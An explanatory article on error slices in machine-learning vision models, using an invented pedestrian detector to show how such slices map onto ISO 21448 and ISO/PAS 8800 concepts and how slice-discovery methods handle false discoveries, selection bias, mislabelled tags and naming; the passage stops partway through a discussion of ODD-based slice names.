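# From discovered error slices to safety requirements, data collection and residual-risk arguments

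## What is an error slice, and what does ISO 21448 ask developers to do about it?

An error slice, sometimes called a weak slice, is a group of inputs that share some property and on which a machine-learning model errs clearly more often than it does on average. Examples might be foggy pictures for an image classifier or X-rays from one hospital for a medical model. People can find slices by hand, by sorting test results by the available labels, or they can use a slice discovery method, an algorithm that searches the test results for groups with unusually many errors.

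In road vehicles, learned models find pedestrians, cars and traffic signs in camera images, so an error slice can lead to a collision. The car industry's standard for such weaknesses is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in June 2022. It covers the danger from systems that work as built but are still not good enough. "Error slice" is not among the 34 terms it defines, so a team that finds one has to describe it in the standard's vocabulary, and can make many mistakes in doing so.

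### An invented pedestrian detector

The detector in this example is imaginary, and all figures about it are invented.

A camera behind the windscreen feeds images to a neural network, which draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. An automated driving function uses the boxes to decide when to brake. The developers designed the function for city streets at speeds up to 50 km/h, by day and by night. They test the network on images in which annotators have marked 20,000 pedestrians, and count the marked pedestrians without a matching box. The network misses 1,200 of the 20,000, a miss rate of 6%.

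The developers then run a slice discovery method over the results. It flags a group that they label "night and dark clothing". The network misses 88 of the 400 pedestrians in this group, a miss rate of 22%, which is nearly four times the average.

The overall miss rate barely reflects this, because the slice holds only 2% of the pedestrians and about 7% of the misses. Outside the slice, the detector misses 1,112 of 19,600 pedestrians, or 5.7%. Lowering the slice's miss rate to that level would only reduce the overall rate from 6% to 5.7%. But the 6% figure applies only to the test set's mix of pedestrians. On a winter evening when 30% of the people on the street walk in the dark in dark coats, a detector with the same miss rates inside and outside the slice would miss about 10.6% of pedestrians.

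### Why the standard for faults does not cover it

Carmakers had the ISO 26262 series long before ISO 21448. It covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Such malfunctions include a memory chip that fails at random and a software bug that drops every tenth camera frame.

The invented detector has no such fault. The camera delivers its images, and the processor computes what the trained network prescribes. Replacing every component with a new one would not prevent the 88 misses. ISO (2022) distinguishes such cases from those covered by the ISO 26262 series, which assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with deviations from it. A detector that runs as designed but overlooks a man in a black coat does not deviate from its intended functionality.

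A badly trained network could be considered a kind of design fault, and ISO acknowledges that a reader could interpret such weaknesses as systematic faults. But it says that the measures against them are different and complement those of ISO 26262. That seems right for learned models, because a reviewer can't find and correct the weakness in a single line of code, and the developers may learn of it only by testing under the right conditions.

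A table in the introduction to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 shows which standards cover which safety topics. It assigns hacking to ISO/SAE 21434, eye damage from a lidar beam to standards specific to the technology, and system faults to ISO 26262. "Functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" have a separate row, which assigns them to ISO 21448. The draft circulated for comment a year earlier, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), has no row for AI in the same table, although its introduction already includes functions that use machine learning.

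ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 overlap somewhat. Both cover weather and other environmental effects, so a team with 88 misses at night should first check whether a failing camera caused them.

### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. ISO calls a risk unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". It sets no numerical threshold and leaves developers to set acceptance criteria, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour.

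A functional insufficiency is a gap in either the specification or performance. ISO's example of a specification gap is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because nobody specified it. Its examples of a performance gap include a sensor with limited range. The 2021 draft uses the term "performance limitation" where the 2022 edition uses "performance insufficiency". The invented detector could have either kind of gap. The developers may never have specified how well it must detect people in dark clothes at night, or they may have done so and the network falls short.

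An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour. The definition also covers conditions under which a system fails to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse, such as a driver not watching the road.

For the detector, the chain would start with a triggering condition, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat stepping off an unlit kerb. The network is weak at detecting such figures (the functional insufficiency) and misses the pedestrian. ISO calls this wrong output of a single element an output insufficiency. The car then does not brake, which is hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. Whether anyone gets hurt still depends on the rest of the scenario and on whether somebody gains control in time.

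A missed box is thus several steps away from an injury. If the car relies on the camera alone, the miss may lead directly to hazardous behaviour, and ISO calls this a single-point functional insufficiency. If the hazardous behaviour occurs only when a radar also fails to detect the pedestrian, the insufficiency is multiple-point. The 88 misses in the test set are output insufficiencies, and the test set contains no information about the radar.

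The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of specific conditions, such as road type, speed, time of day or weather, for which the developers have specified the driving automation system. The slice matters because the invented function's ODD includes night. Removing night from the ODD would not fully solve the problem. ISO 21448 classifies a driver switching on a system outside its ODD as direct misuse, and such misuse is itself a potential triggering condition if developers can reasonably foresee it.

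### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists these areas and describes the goal of SOTIF work as evaluating and reducing the risk in areas 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios).

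| Area | Kind of scenario | Example with the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses in daylight; tests show that the car brakes |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A pedestrian in dark clothes crosses at night; tests show that the car brakes too late |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The same crossing, before anybody had looked for it |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A pedestrian in a carnival costume, whom the detector would find but whom no test includes |

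Slice discovery appeals to safety engineers because it could move hazardous scenarios from area 3 (unknown) to area 2 (known). A scenario is just as dangerous after the move, and the risk falls only when the developers change something. One discovery also doesn't show how much remains in area 3, and estimating that is a separate statistical problem.

### The path through the clauses

The 2022 edition has thirteen clauses. Clauses 1 to 4 give the scope, definitions and an overview. Clause 5 covers specification and design. Clause 6 covers hazard identification and the acceptance criteria for residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. Developers would normally find a slice later, once they have a trained model to test.

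The slice would enter at clause 7, "Identification and evaluation of potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions". The 2021 draft did not have the second "potential". ISO reserves the word for cases in which nobody has yet established that the condition can bring about the reaction, and a slice that a search algorithm has just found is such a case. The clause has one heading for planning algorithms and another for sensors and actuators. A learned detector falls somewhat awkwardly between sensing and computation, and the standard's guidance on machine learning is in an informative annex. Clause 7 ends with an estimate of whether the system's response to the triggering conditions is acceptable. To make that estimate for the invented detector, the team would have to find out what the car does when the network misses somebody.

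If the response is not acceptable, the developers go on to clause 8, on functional modifications. Its headings amount to a menu:

- System modification. The team could retrain the network or fit a better camera.
- Functional restrictions, such as a lower top speed at night.
- Handing over authority, for example to a driver.
- Measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Clause 8 also has a heading on updating the input to "Specification and design" (clause 5), so developers who modify the system return to that earlier stage with the changed version. This matters more for learned models than for most components, because a retrained network is in a sense a new network, and a search of its test results may flag different slices.

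Clause 9 covers the strategy for verification and validation, and clause 10 covers carrying it out on scenarios the developers already know. Clause 10 was titled "Evaluation of known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)" in the draft and "Evaluation of known scenarios" in the 2022 standard. The broader title suits a repaired slice, which the team hopes is no longer hazardous but must still test. The clause has separate headings for verifying sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. For the detector, verifying sensing would include remeasuring the miss rate for dark-clothed pedestrians at night. Verifying the integrated system might involve sending a dummy in a dark coat across a test track after sunset and checking whether the car stops. ISO's introduction lists simulation runs and the deliberate injection of potential triggering conditions among its examples of tests.

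Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios and the residual risk from them. The clause titles do not settle where the search for slices belongs. It looks like a method of analysis, and so part of clause 7, when it is run on development data. It could also count as a probe of area 3 under clause 11 if the developers have not used the data before. It would be sensible to state which purpose a search served, because a team that has already tuned its model on a dataset can hardly use the same dataset to look for unknown scenarios.

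In clause 12, the developers evaluate whether they have achieved SOTIF and recommend for or against release. In practice, this decision rests on a structured argument called the safety case. Clause 13, which the 2019 forerunner of the standard lacked, covers operation. Its headings include topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving SOTIF issues. If data from cars on the road began to show late braking for people with umbrellas, for example, the developers would handle that pattern under clause 13 and would have to take it back to the analysis in clause 7.

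### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds, and where the two documents stand

ISO 21448 covers sensors, planners and drivers as well as learned models, and it offers little guidance on training data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) provides that guidance. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a lighter kind of document than a full International Standard. It extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle but leaves hazard analysis to those two standards.

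Its main contribution for a team with an error slice is a causal model that traces a functional insufficiency back to its sources. UL, a company that certifies products, gives the example of a training set that lacks a certain kind of animal because it was incompletely specified. The model trained on that set later fails to detect the animal or mistakes it for something else. The triggering condition is the presence of the animal on the road. In this account, developers have to describe both that condition and the gap in the data that caused the weakness.

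Several headings in ISO/PAS 8800 correspond closely to the work that a slice creates. The section on safety analysis based on test results is the natural place for slice discovery. Others cover metric thresholds, safety analysis of datasets, field data collection, and the retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment of a model. Developers should not expect the document to give a permitted miss rate, however. ISO states in the introduction that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk are not possible, because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. The document concentrates instead on the principles of a project-specific argument, so developers must still argue whether a 22% miss rate is tolerable on a 2% slice.

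Both documents are under revision. Work on a new ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute, DIN. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and its registered scope is identical to that of the 2022 edition. A working draft comes well before a public draft like the one ISO circulated in 2021, so the 2022 text remains in force.

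ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It has registered projects for a series of full International Standards under the same number. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to cover definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* is to cover the general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle.

### A pattern in a dataset and a condition in the world

The central difficulty remains that a slice and a triggering condition are different kinds of things. A slice is a statistical pattern in where a particular network's misses cluster within a particular set of images, whereas a triggering condition is a situation on the road that leads a car to do something dangerous.

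ISO's example of a triggering condition shows how much one can differ from an error slice. An automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to this mistake, not the sign itself, and ISO does not say what that circumstance is. It could be low sun, or a bend that puts the sign straight ahead of the car. A slice discovery method run on that system might return a group of misread road signs without identifying what led the system to misread them.

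The invented slice has the same gap. People labelled its 400 pedestrians "night and dark clothing", but most of them may also have stood far from the camera, or many may have come from a single drive with a smeared windscreen (ISO 21448 mentions the windscreen's optical properties as something that can matter for a camera). In either case, the label would fit the pattern but misstate the condition behind the errors, and a requirement about dark clothing would direct developers to the wrong problem.

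Another difference is that a triggering condition belongs to a scenario, which ISO defines as a sequence of scenes, each of them a snapshot. A test set of separate images contains only snapshots. The 22% can therefore include both a woman the detector misses in one frame but finds a fraction of a second later, with no effect on the braking, and a woman it misses in every frame until the car reaches her.

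ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so the 22% miss rate alone doesn't measure it. To estimate risk, the developers also need to know how often the car will meet such pedestrians, how long the misses last, what the other sensors report and how fast the car is going. The test results contain almost none of this. The 22% may also overstate the detector's true miss rate for this group. The algorithm picked the group from a great many candidates because its error rate was high, and with only 400 pedestrians in it, some of the excess could be luck.

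## Is a discovered slice real or an artefact of the search?

Chance plays a large part in slice discovery because the search compares so many groups. Suppose a team tests a group of inputs on which the model errs no more than elsewhere. At the usual 5% significance level, there is a 5% risk that chance alone will make the group look weak. If the team tests 10,000 such groups, it should expect about 500 false alarms. This is called the multiple-comparisons problem. Even eight tests carry a 34% risk of at least one false alarm, as Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*.

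False alarms can outnumber real findings. If 200 of the 10,000 groups were truly weak and the tests caught all of them, a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 490 of the other 9,800. About 71% of the flagged groups (490 of 690) would then be false alarms.

The groups also overlap, as "night and dark clothing" overlaps with "night and rain". Overlap doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster, because a few images that the model happens to get wrong can lower the scores of hundreds of related groups at once. A long list of similar slices is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

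### 11,357 error slices for one small model

Recent tools such as *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) search on this scale. *HiBug2* used a GPT model to tag every image in a test set with attributes such as pose, clothing colour and lighting, then searched the combinations of three tags. It counted a combination as an error slice if the tested model's average score on it was at least 0.2 below its overall score (on a scale from 0 to 1), and discarded combinations with fewer than 10 samples.

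The search returned 11,357 error slices for the smallest version of RTMPose, a model that locates people's joints in images, on a test set of 7,057 images. For YOLOv8, an object detector, it returned 4,808 among the cars and pedestrians in 2,481 street images.

Slices can outnumber images because each image belongs to many slices. With 40 attributes, for example, every image falls into 9,880 three-tag combinations. If each attribute has three possible tags, there are 266,760 combinations to search.

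Ten samples is also very few. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images. On ten images from a group that is no harder than average, it has a 12% chance of getting four or more wrong, which would put its accuracy on that group at least 0.2 below average. With 100 images, the chance of a gap that large falls to about four in a million. The 12% figure does not apply directly to RTMPose and YOLOv8, because Chen and colleagues scored those models on how closely their joints and boxes fit, and such scores may vary less than right-or-wrong answers. But the definition of an error slice includes no significance test, and the threshold stays at 0.2 however many combinations the search tries.

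Chen and colleagues write that slices "do not necessarily correspond to distinct bugs", so 11,357 is not a count of separate weaknesses. In a small experiment, training on one slice also improved performance on the slices that overlapped with it.

There is some evidence that the slices are more than noise. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of the slices between models and found an average overlap of 86% for four object detectors, 73% for the pose models and only 31% for three image classifiers. Purely random errors would not produce such agreement between the detectors. However, all the detectors ran on the same images, so a handful of badly blurred photographs could have lowered the scores of the same slices for each of them. The overlap therefore suggests that those particular images are hard, but does not establish that new images with the same tags would be.

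### How Slice Finder limits false discoveries

Developers of earlier tools knew about this statistical problem. Chung and colleagues built Slice Finder for tables of data such as census records, and required each slice to pass two tests. They compared the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, inside the slice with that on the rest of the data. They then used a Welch's t-test to check whether the difference was larger than chance would plausibly produce, given the size of both groups and the spread of their losses.

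The other test concerns the effect size, which measures how large the difference is:

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

An effect size of 1.0 means the two groups differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect-size test filters out trivial differences that are statistically significant only because the dataset is huge, while the significance test filters out large effects that may be flukes because the group is tiny. In one comparison, Chung and colleagues left out the significance test for simplicity, and the largest effect size on their list of census slices, 1.07, belonged to a slice of five people.

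Slice Finder uses a procedure called α-investing to account for the number of comparisons. The search starts with a budget of permitted error, say 0.05. Each test draws on the budget, and each significant result adds to it. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries at or below 5% of the expected number of all discoveries. The search tests simple, large slices with big effects first and uses its whole budget on each test, on the assumption that most real weaknesses turn up early. However, a test without a significant result can leave little budget for later slices.

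The best-known alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 10,000 candidates, each slice would need a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the slice were harmless) below 0.000005. Many real but modest weaknesses would not meet that threshold. The team must also know the number of tests in advance, whereas α-investing lets a user keep exploring. On census data, α-investing identified problematic slices slightly more accurately than Bonferroni or the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A later tool, *AutoSlicer* (2022), also keeps only slices that pass a p-value threshold and a minimum size.

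### How SliceLine trades error against size

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replaced the tests with a single score and an algorithm that finds the highest-scoring slices exactly:

score = w × (slice error / overall error − 1) − (1 − w) × (size of dataset / size of slice − 1)

The first part of the score rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The weight w (α in the paper) sets the balance between them. A slice qualifies only if its score is above zero and it holds at least 32 samples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

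The invented pedestrian slice contains 400 of the 20,000 pedestrians and has a miss rate of 22%, against 6% overall. With w at 0.95, the value in most of their experiments, its score is 0.95 × 2.67 − 0.05 × 49, or about 0.08, so it just qualifies. If its miss rate were 17%, the score would be −0.71 and the search would drop it. With w at 0.99, the 22% slice would score 2.15 and qualify comfortably.

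A positive score therefore mostly reflects how much the developers care about small groups. That makes sense for a team that wants to improve average performance, but in a safety analysis a rare group can matter a great deal.

Sagadeeva and Boehm do not correct for multiple comparisons. They consider false discoveries unlikely because each slice must have a minimum size, the search returns only a short list, and people inspect that list with the help of statistical tests. This is plausible for their census dataset of 2.46 million records. The search evaluated 39,309 slices with two or three conditions, but each had to contain at least 24,583 records, and an average over that many records varies little by chance. With a test set of 3,000 images, the minimum would be 32 images, and the argument would be much weaker.

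### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Chance alone can't plausibly explain the hypothetical slice's 22% miss rate. If 10,000 separate groups of 400 pedestrians all had a true miss rate of 6%, the highest observed rate would typically be only about 11%.

Chance can exaggerate a real weakness. If 100 groups of 400 pedestrians each had a true miss rate of 17%, most of the measured rates would fall between 13% and 21%, and the worst would typically be about 22%. A search that returns the worst group is therefore subject to selection bias: it tends to return a group whose measured rate was raised by chance. On new pedestrians, that group's miss rate would probably fall back towards 17%. Procedures such as α-investing limit how many harmless slices get onto the list, but they do not correct the inflated error rates of the real ones.

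The bias can be worse if the algorithm uses the errors to draw group boundaries. At the extreme, it could put every missed pedestrian into one group with a miss rate of 100%, which wouldn't help developers predict whether the model will miss the next pedestrian. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, saw a similar result when they ran DOMINO, a method that clusters images, on an image classifier's results. Its top slice had an error rate of 62% and contained 64% of the classifier's errors. They doubt that one human concept could account for so many errors.

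A team can check whether a slice is real with a confirmation set, which is fresh labelled data that was not used in the search. The team first writes down the slice's definition, then collects new examples that fit it and measures the error rate once. Because nobody chose these examples for their errors, selection does not inflate the measured error rate.

The developers of the invented detector collect 300 new examples of pedestrians in dark clothing at night. The network misses 51 of them, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13–22%. The whole interval is far above the 5.7% miss rate outside the slice, so the weakness is real, though probably smaller than the search suggested. Chance may have raised the miss rate in the original 400, or the description may also fit some easier pedestrians whom the algorithm had left out of its group.

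The interval is only valid under certain conditions:

- **The cases must be independent.** If the 300 marked pedestrians were really 60 people in five frames each, the set could be worth only about 100 independent cases. The interval would then widen to about 11–26%.
- **The definition must stay fixed.** A team that sees 17% and narrows the slice to "night, dark clothing and more than 30 metres away" has started a new search. It needs new data to confirm the narrower slice.
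- **The number of slices still counts.** If the team confirms 20 slices at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm even if all 20 are harmless. A Bonferroni correction is much less costly here than in the original search, because it divides the 5% by 20 instead of 10,000.

Confirming a slice takes a lot of data. The slice holds 2% of the pedestrians in the test set, so a team that collected images at random would need about 15,000 labelled pedestrians to get 300 from the slice. Driving at night would be faster, but the drives should cover new streets and different cars, or the new data may share the peculiarities of the old. A smaller set would cost less, but with 5 misses among 30 pedestrians, the confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 7–34%, which is too wide to support a requirement.

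### When a model assigns the tags

The calculation so far assumes that the team knows which pedestrians belong to the slice. In large datasets, a model often assigns the tags, and it makes mistakes. Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to tag pedestrians by attributes that safety engineers might include in an ODD, then checked 60 samples per attribute by hand. They estimated that the tag for dark clothes was correct for 76% of the pedestrians who received it in one driving dataset, 65% in another and 82% in a railway dataset.

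Wrong tags usually make a weakness look smaller than it is, because they mix ordinary pedestrians into the slice and bring its error rate closer to the average. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags will not change a slice's average performance. That is reasonable for large slices with accurate tags, but in a slice of ten, three wrong tags make up 30% of the sample.

Gannamaneni and colleagues derived a correction. P is the precision of the tag, meaning the share of tagged pedestrians who truly belong to the slice. N is the share of untagged pedestrians who truly don't belong to it. The correction also uses the error rates that the team observes inside and outside the tagged group:

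true slice error = (error inside × N − error outside × (1 − P)) / (P + N − 1)

Suppose a model had tagged the 300 fresh pedestrians, with P = 0.70 and N = 0.99. The detector misses 17% of the tagged pedestrians and 5.8% of the untagged ones. The formula gives (0.17 × 0.99 − 0.058 × 0.30) / 0.69, or about 22%.

The same result follows from counting. Of the 300 tagged pedestrians, 210 belong to the slice and 90 are there by mistake. The 90 have the ordinary miss rate of about 5.6%, so they account for 5 of the 51 misses. The other 46 misses fall on the 210 real members, which is 22%. (It is a coincidence of the invented figures that the original search also gave 22%.)

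If P + N is close to 1, the tag carries almost no information and the formula breaks down. Gannamaneni and colleagues discard such slices. In an experiment with portraits, this removed the slice "wearing a hat and pale skin", which had ranked first before the correction because CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin.

The formula also assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the tagger's. Among people who really wear dark clothes at night, and separately among everyone else, the detector must miss those the tagger labelled correctly at the same rate as those it labelled wrongly. This is a strong assumption, because darkness and blur can confuse both models. If the 90 wrongly tagged pedestrians stood in deep shadow and the detector missed 10% of them, they would account for 9 misses. The true slice error would then be 20%, and the formula would overstate it. If the tagger overlooked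 the darkest figures and the detector missed most of them too, the formula would understate the slice error.

Gannamaneni and colleagues found that independence does not always hold. Their full equation has extra terms for the dependence, but estimating them takes so much human checking that they leave them out in practice. The portrait experiment gives an idea of how far off the shortened formula can be. They tested whether a classifier recognised the people in 202,599 celebrity portraits as persons, and since the dataset came with its own annotations, they could compare the corrected error rates with the true ones. All of the top seven slices involved hats:

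| Slice: wearing a hat and … | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| no eyeglasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| no goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The observed error was too low in all seven slices, by 16 percentage points on average. The corrected error was too high in six, and was off by about 10 points on average. The correction helped overall, but it made the estimate worse for people who were not smiling. Dependence between the two models or errors in the estimated precision could explain the overshoot. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that it is safer to overestimate an error than to underestimate it. That is a fair rule for deciding which slices to investigate, but a developer who has to show that a detector meets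 a numerical limit needs a more accurate figure.

Checking only 60 tags adds uncertainty. If 42 of the 60 are right, the precision could plausibly be from 0.57 to 0.80, and the corrected miss rate in the example would range from about 20% to 25%, before counting the uncertainty in the 17% itself. For a confirmation set of a few hundred cases, it is simpler to have people check every tag. The developers of the invented detector did this for all 300 pedestrians, so their 17% needs no correction.

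## Can people name what a slice has in common?

The developers of the invented detector could collect 300 new examples because their slice had a name, "night and dark clothing". Where a name comes from depends on the search method. Some methods, which Chen and colleagues call slice-then-tag, group the failures first and then describe each group. Others, which they call tag-then-slice, tag every image first and then search combinations of tags, so each slice has a description from the start.

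### Clusters that need a name

A neural network represents each image as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images usually have similar embeddings. Spotlight, which d'Eon and colleagues published in 2022, searches the tested model's own embeddings for dense regions where the model performs badly. People then have to name what the images in each region have in common. Domino, also published in 2022, uses embeddings from CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. It clusters images with similar content and similar errors, then picks the phrases closest to each cluster.

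Neither method needs a list of possible causes, so either could pick up a factor that nobody had thought of. But the members of a cluster may not share a single human concept. Gannamaneni and colleagues inspected the worst slices that Spotlight, Domino and a third method found among celebrity portraits, and struggled to tell what was distinctive about any of them. Automatic captions don't always help. Chen and colleagues cite "a photo of setup by banana" as an unhelpful one from earlier research.

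Other captions make sense but are wrong. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) applied Domino's captioning to a group of women whom a model had misclassified as men. One of the resulting keywords was "man", which may only repeat the model's wrong answer.

Newer tools use language models to explain the clusters. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clustered the errors of object detectors by the appearance of each object and its surroundings. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, then described each error, and GPT-3.5 put follow-up questions to it for up to ten rounds before writing an explanation. For one cluster, GPT-3.5's explanation was that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that towels and pillows had hidden part of the dog, or that the detector had found only part of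 it. The tool's explanations also missed cases where small size was the problem, even after Yan and colleagues added the object's relative size to the prompt. Newer models might make fewer such mistakes, but people would still have to check the explanations.

### Tags that limit the search

Tagging avoids the naming problem, but a person or a model still has to write the list of tags. In HiBug2, the GPT model that tags the images also writes the list. It proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by comparing pairs of images and partly by suggesting what might make the task difficult. It then writes a fixed set of tags for each attribute. Gannamaneni and colleagues instead started with a human-written list, based on a published scheme for describing pedestrians in automotive ODDs.

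These methods can't reveal a factor that is missing from the list. Yan and colleagues ran a tool that searches combinations of visible objects, such as "bus" and "car". It missed a weak slice of overlapping cars because it had tags for the objects but none for their relative positions. It also missed slices for snow and for small objects.

The length of the list matters too. Gannamaneni and colleagues searched only for missed objects, because almost anything can cause a false alarm and the list would have to cover most of what a camera might see. They also removed small pedestrians before searching, partly because small size would have dominated the results. That is reasonable for finding new weaknesses, but if distance were the real problem in the invented slice, such a search could easily miss it.

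Konforti and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use only those predictions to choose an answer. It clusters the model's errors by the predicted concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which errors belong to it. When a model had to add two handwritten digits, the method found a cluster in which the model misread a right-hand 3 as a 2.

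They measured performance by taking the ten most typical images of a discovered slice and counting how many belonged to a known weakness. This share, called precision@10, was 78–100% for their method across four datasets and 41–86% for Domino on the same models. Their method needs complete and accurate concept labels, so it can't name a factor outside the labelled concepts either. It also wouldn't work directly on an ordinary detector like the invented one, which has no layer of named concepts.

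### How often people get the name right

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from clusters. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, on its results for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They took 20 slices from each method and added 20 random samples of the model's errors as a baseline.

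Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 images, described a group on which they thought the model underperformed, and marked the images that fitted the description. This gave 180 hypotheses, three per slice.

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues collected up to 40 images that matched the description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. They found enough images to check 136 hypotheses.

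| What the students saw | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino slices | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's improvement over the random errors was statistically significant, and about a quarter of the hypotheses from its slices were still wrong. The 35% baseline suggests that people can often guess what is hard for a model from a handful of unsorted mistakes.

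The number of images that fitted a hypothesis had almost no relation to whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select failures within a group, even if the model does well on the rest of it. Suppose 2,000 pedestrians in the invented test set carried backpacks, and the detector missed 120 of them, the usual 6%. An algorithm could fill a slice with some of those 120, and people would agree on the name "backpacks" even though backpacks did not affect the miss rate.

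The three students often disagreed, too. They gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot (one was "broccoli on pizza") and three different descriptions for 30%. A safety team that asks one engineer to name a cluster may therefore get a name that a colleague wouldn't have chosen.

This was a small study, and the participants were students rather than safety engineers. Johnson and colleagues also drew the matching images from the data the algorithms had searched, so those images were not a confirmation set. The 44 hypotheses they couldn't check may well have included rare conditions, which can matter a lot in a safety analysis.

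Comparable studies from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Yan and colleagues asked experts to try their tool and rate it. The experts liked it overall, but two found that its explanations could be superficial and miss the specific reasons for the errors. The ratings don't measure how often users would reach a correct conclusion.

### Starting with a hypothesis

In *GH-ESD* (December 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple propose reversing the order by starting with possible descriptions of failures and then checking each one on individual objects. They argue that separate tags can't properly express relations such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" or "a dumpster that looks like a truck".

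The method has three steps:

1. **Write hypotheses.** A language model lists conditions that would probably make the task difficult. It also turns recurring patterns in image captions into further hypotheses.
2. **Match them to objects.** A vision-language model looks at each marked object and judges whether the hypothesis applies. The relative strength of "yes" and "no" in its output gives a score from 0 to 1.
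3. **Look for a trend.** Among objects that score above 0.5, the method checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It sorts the objects by score, fits a line to the errors within a sliding window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

The matching step includes objects that the detector found as well as those it missed, which addresses the main problem in the study by Johnson and colleagues. For the invented backpacks, the method would also count the 1,880 people the detector found, and errors should not rise consistently with the score.

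The trend test has weaknesses. A window can contain as few as five objects, and taking the steepest of many slopes introduces the same selection bias as taking the worst of many slices. The method might also reject a condition that is equally harmful at every score above 0.5, because it would have no real upward trend. Zhang and colleagues tried a rank correlation with a significance test instead, which gave almost the same overall accuracy and remained stable when they corrected for multiple comparisons.

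The benchmark built to evaluate GH-ESD uses more than 12,000 images. Three senior researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 weak slices for object detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these definitions and to a similar set for segmentation. On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision@10 of 73%, compared with 63% for HiBug2. It returned 102 slices, while HiBug2 returned 3,666. About 74% of GH-ESD's slices matched one the researchers had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

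These results probably overstate how well the method works. Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' errors outside the defined slices with correct answers, so the benchmark contains less random noise than an ordinary test set. The same language model also wrote the hypotheses and judged whether the slices corresponded.

Most of the performance came from general knowledge. Precision@10 was 62% with only the hypotheses that the language model wrote from the task description, and 21% with only those derived from the images. GH-ESD therefore seems better at expressing and checking plausible suspicions than at finding surprises, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its hypotheses may be incomplete. They also don't report a test of whether people understand the results correctly. The method makes it less likely that a well-named slice is harmless, but it will still miss any factor that neither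 the language model nor the captions mention.

### Should the search use only the terms of the ODD?

Safety engineers have good reason to want slice names from the ODD. If a slice is called "night" rather than "cluster 7", they can estimate how often the car will drive at night, schedule tests after sunset and consider a lower speed limit after dark. Gannamaneni and colleagues similarly argue that with predefined dimensions, slices relate to properties that safety experts already consider important, and developers know what data to collect.

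A short list also reduces the number of false alarms. With 10 attributes of two tags each, there are only 200 slices with one or two tags.

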